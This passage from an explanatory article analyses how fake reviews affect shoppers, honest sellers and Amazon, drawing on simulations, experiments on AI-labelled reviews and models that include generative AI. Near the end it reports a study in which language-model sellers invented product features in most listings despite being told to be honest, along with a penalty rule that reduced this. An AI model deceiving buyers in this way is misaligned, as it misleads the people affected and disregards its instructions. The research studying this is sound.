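| Units sold by honest sellers | 4.46m | −2.6% | −1.5% | −4.1% |
| Cheats' profits | $13.5m | +30.2% | −3.5% | +27.7% |
| Honest sellers' profits | $86.7m | −3.2% | −1.7% | −4.9% |
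| Amazon's revenue | $18.8m | +0.7% | −1.7% | −1.0% |

The last column is the model's version of the market the researchers observed. Compared with a market without fakes, cheats gained $3.7 million in profit. Honest sellers lost $4.3 million, shoppers $1.1 million and Amazon about $0.2 million. In these markets, honest sellers lost about four times as much as shoppers, though debate about fake reviews usually focuses on deceived shoppers.

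The loss to shoppers works out at 21 cents per unit sold, but the draft itself gives an average of 24 cents in one place and 15 cents in another. According to UCLA Anderson Review's summary, the 2025 version estimates that cheats' sales rise by 27.2% and honest sellers' sales fall by 4.4%, so the estimates have changed only a little.

In *The Impact of Fake Reviews on Demand and Welfare*, Akesson, Hahn and colleagues (2023) estimated a much larger loss, 12 cents per dollar spent against roughly one cent in the Amazon model. In their experiment, 10,000 people in the United Kingdom chose among five equally priced products on a site resembling Amazon. Some of the gap probably comes from this set-up, because one product was inferior and participants could not use its price as a warning or see a rival cut its price in response.

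### Why misinformation does most of the damage

Take two products that each show 80% positive reviews. The first is honest. Half of the second one's reviews are fake, so only 60% of its genuine reviews are positive. A shopper with the survey's average beliefs thinks there is a 40% chance that either seller cheats, and that a cheat's reviews are 38% fake. If the seller cheats, the genuine share of positive reviews would be (80 − 38)/62, or 68%. The shopper therefore expects

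0.4 × 68% + 0.6 × 80% = 75%

from both products. (This leaves out what shoppers know about products in general, which the full model includes.) The honest product looks five points worse than it is and the cheat 15 points better. Mistrust has shrunk the cheat's unearned advantage, but it hasn't helped the shopper choose between them, because it lowers both products alike.

Mistrust alone causes milder mistakes. A shopper who discounts every rating may buy a slightly worse product, or nothing, but will rarely mistake a bad product for a good one. With prices fixed, Gandhi and colleagues counted 149,905 purchase mistakes from mistrust alone, which cost shoppers about 45 cents each.

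Price changes more than made up for this. A seller with an excellent rating can charge extra only if shoppers believe the rating. Otherwise, it has to compete on price. Mistrust alone lowered shoppers' welfare by 0.04% when prices were fixed and raised it by 0.15% when sellers could change prices. In the 2025 version, Gandhi and colleagues conclude more cautiously that price competition largely offsets the harm of mistrust. The money shoppers save is money honest sellers no longer earn, and the model doesn't account for whether those sellers would keep making good products for less.

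### What Amazon would gain from policing

Amazon's revenue from these sales is a share of what shoppers spend. Misinformation makes them spend more because they overestimate what they are buying, and mistrust makes them spend less. The next table shows how each policy would change the observed market in the same simulations.

| Policy | Amazon's revenue | Consumer welfare | Honest sellers' profits |
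|---|---|---|---|
| Remove all fakes, but shoppers stay mistrustful | −0.8% | +0.8% | +3.3% |
| Remove all fakes and restore trust | +1.0% | +0.7% | +5.2% |
| Restore trust and leave the fakes | +1.7% | −0.1% | +1.8% |

Of the three policies, removing fake reviews without telling anyone is the best for shoppers and the worst for Amazon. Leaving the fakes up and persuading shoppers that they are gone is the worst for shoppers and the best for Amazon. Gandhi and colleagues doubt that this last policy could work for long, because buyers would keep receiving products that did not match their ratings. Until buyers noticed, though, a platform would earn more from advertising its enforcement than from enforcing, and would need to remove only enough fakes to stay credible.

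UCLA Anderson Review describes Amazon's current policy as quiet removal, which is only partly right because Amazon publishes yearly totals of the suspected fake reviews it blocks. If shoppers believe those totals, its policy falls somewhere between the first two rows of the table.

Versions of the research differ on whether fakes help Amazon overall. According to the text of the 2024 draft, they raise its revenue slightly, but the table in the same draft shows a 1% fall. Slides for *The Welfare Consequences of Fake Reviews* (Gandhi and Hollenbeck, 2023), presented at the US Federal Trade Commission, show a 0.2% fall, and the 2025 version concludes that fakes harm the platform. The tables and the latest version agree on a small loss. A 1% gain from an honest and trusted system is still a weak incentive, because Amazon would have to pay for the policing and could end up in the first row if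 shoppers failed to notice.

Fines could change this calculation. The maximum British fine is a tenth of worldwide turnover, so a one in 12 chance of it would outweigh the 0.8% of turnover that quiet removal costs, even if all of Amazon's turnover came from markets like these.

### More fakes, or more suspicious shoppers

The simulations hold fixed which sellers cheat, so they don't show how many would start if fakes became cheaper. Gandhi and colleagues did estimate how soon a seller would recover the cost of a first bought review. Most sellers who cheated would do so within a few quarters, but only about half of honest sellers, who usually already have more and better reviews, would do so within two years. Many honest sellers could still profit from fakes but don't buy them, presumably because of conscience or fear of losing their accounts. Cheaper text would tempt few of them, because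 the calculation already leaves out the cost of writing. Many more might start buying fakes if cheating came to seem normal or safe.

If fakes rose to 70% of reviews for the second product described earlier, and 80% of all its reviews were still positive, only a third of its genuine reviews would be positive. Shoppers with unchanged beliefs would still expect 75%, so they would overrate it by 42 percentage points instead of 15.

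Suppose instead that fakes stay at half of the reviews, but shoppers become much more suspicious and believe there is a 70% chance that any seller cheats and that 60% of a cheat's reviews are fake. They then expect 59% from both products, which is almost exactly right for the cheat but 21 points too low for the honest seller. More scepticism shifts the harm from shoppers to honest sellers, and new products with few reviews are the least likely to overcome it. Similarly, trading in small companies fell after the paid stock articles came to light, even though most of the articles were genuine.

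Scepticism at the level the survey found doesn't take away the reward for cheating. In the simulations, fakes added $4.1 million to cheats' profits when shoppers trusted reviews and $4.2 million when they didn't. Only much deeper mistrust would make fakes worthless, and it would make honest reviews nearly worthless too. Shoppers would then probably lose the small gain they got from mistrust.

A moderate amount of education about fakes can help. In the experiment by Akesson and colleagues, an educational message cut the loss from fake reviews by 44%.

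### An AI label and a verified experience

Generative AI could deepen mistrust even where no seller is cheating, if readers suspect that a machine wrote a review. *Generative AI and the Perceived Quality of User-Generated Content* (Knight, Bart and Yang, 2025) reports three experiments that tested this. In the first, participants rated reviews written by people and by ChatGPT, with labels that were sometimes false. They rated reviews labelled as AI-written less useful, helpful and persuasive, whether a person or ChatGPT had written them. Among reviews labelled as human, they rated the AI-written ones as highly as the others.

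In a second experiment, Knight and colleagues tested whether readers penalised AI reviews because they disliked machine prose in general or because they suspected that nobody had used the product. They labelled each review as human-written, AI-written, or human-written and then edited by AI, and told some participants that the review was based on a "verified in-person experience". Readers without that assurance marked down the AI-edited reviews somewhat and the AI-written ones more, but these differences disappeared among readers who received it. Suspicion of fakery therefore explains the penalty much better than dislike of AI does.

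Data from real sites fit this fairly well. Knight and colleagues ran an AI detector on Yelp reviews of 3,082 San Francisco restaurants and on Amazon reviews of camera products. Flagged reviews got fewer "useful" votes on Yelp and fewer "helpful" votes on Amazon, by about a sixth and a seventh of a standard deviation respectively (a measure of how much votes vary between reviews). Yelp reviewers who used more AI after ChatGPT's release got fewer votes than on their own earlier reviews, unless they had the site's "Elite" badge. The same comparison on Amazon was not statistically significant.

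The detector makes mistakes, and votes and ratings are not purchases, so the experiments don't show how much an AI label would reduce sales. But they suggest that a label meant to protect readers would penalise honest customers who asked a chatbot to tidy their wording, while leaving unlabelled fake reviews unaffected.

The verified label has the opposite weakness. In the experiment, where readers had no reason to doubt the label, it fully restored their trust. But paid reviews on Amazon also carry the label, and the more it reassures readers, the more it is worth to a seller who can buy it.

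### Models that include generative AI

Few market models include generative AI explicitly, and those that do rely heavily on assumptions. Zhang (2025), in *AI-Enabled Rent-Seeking*, follows a market whose transparency S lies between 0 and 1. AI improves transparency by γ each period, and manipulation reduces it by δ times the average effort R:

next S = S + γ − δR (plus random shocks)

A manipulator earns βR(1 − S), plus an extra gain from AI, and pays cR². The market is in a steady state only if R = γ/δ. Taken literally, this means there is more manipulation when AI does more for transparency, and the cost of manipulating, c, has no effect on the amount. Both results follow from requiring S to stay constant.

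With the extra AI gain left out and invented values of γ = 0.02, δ = 0.1 and β = c = 1, the market balances at S = 0.6, but this balance is unstable. Just below 0.6, manipulation is more profitable and transparency keeps falling, while just above it, manipulation is less profitable and transparency keeps rising. If the cost of manipulation falls to a tenth, the balance moves to 0.96, and almost every market slides towards complete opacity.

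That alarming prediction comes from one assumption, that manipulation is more profitable in a less transparent market. Zhang chose the functions and their parameters instead of estimating them. In the Amazon simulations, which measure a related effect, mistrust barely changed what cheats earned.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, used language models as sellers that wrote their own product listings and competed for buyers in a simulated marketplace. Although they were told to be honest, the models invented product features in 63% to 80% of listings, depending on the model. These rates were measured, but only in a simulation, and they concern sellers' own claims rather than fake testimony.

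The platform in the simulation can't check the claims and sees only complaints, some of them mistaken. Yang and colleagues propose to lower a seller's reputation r, which runs from 0 to 1, by

c(1 + λr) × (complaint rate − τ)

whenever complaints exceed a tolerated level τ, and by nothing otherwise. They set τ at about 7.5% and λ at about 3.6, so a top-rated seller loses 4.6 times as much reputation as one at the bottom for the same complaints. Combined with a prompt that made sellers reflect after losing reputation, the rule sharply reduced invented claims. Without the penalty, the models went on lying.

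The rule is harsher on top sellers because Yang and colleagues assume that buyers complain less about sellers they trust, which they say a platform cannot learn from complaints. The model also assumes that every complaint comes from a real buyer. A saboteur with cheap text and a few accounts could raise an honest rival's complaint rate from 5% to 15%. The rule would then punish the rival, and would do so more harshly if the rival had a better reputation.
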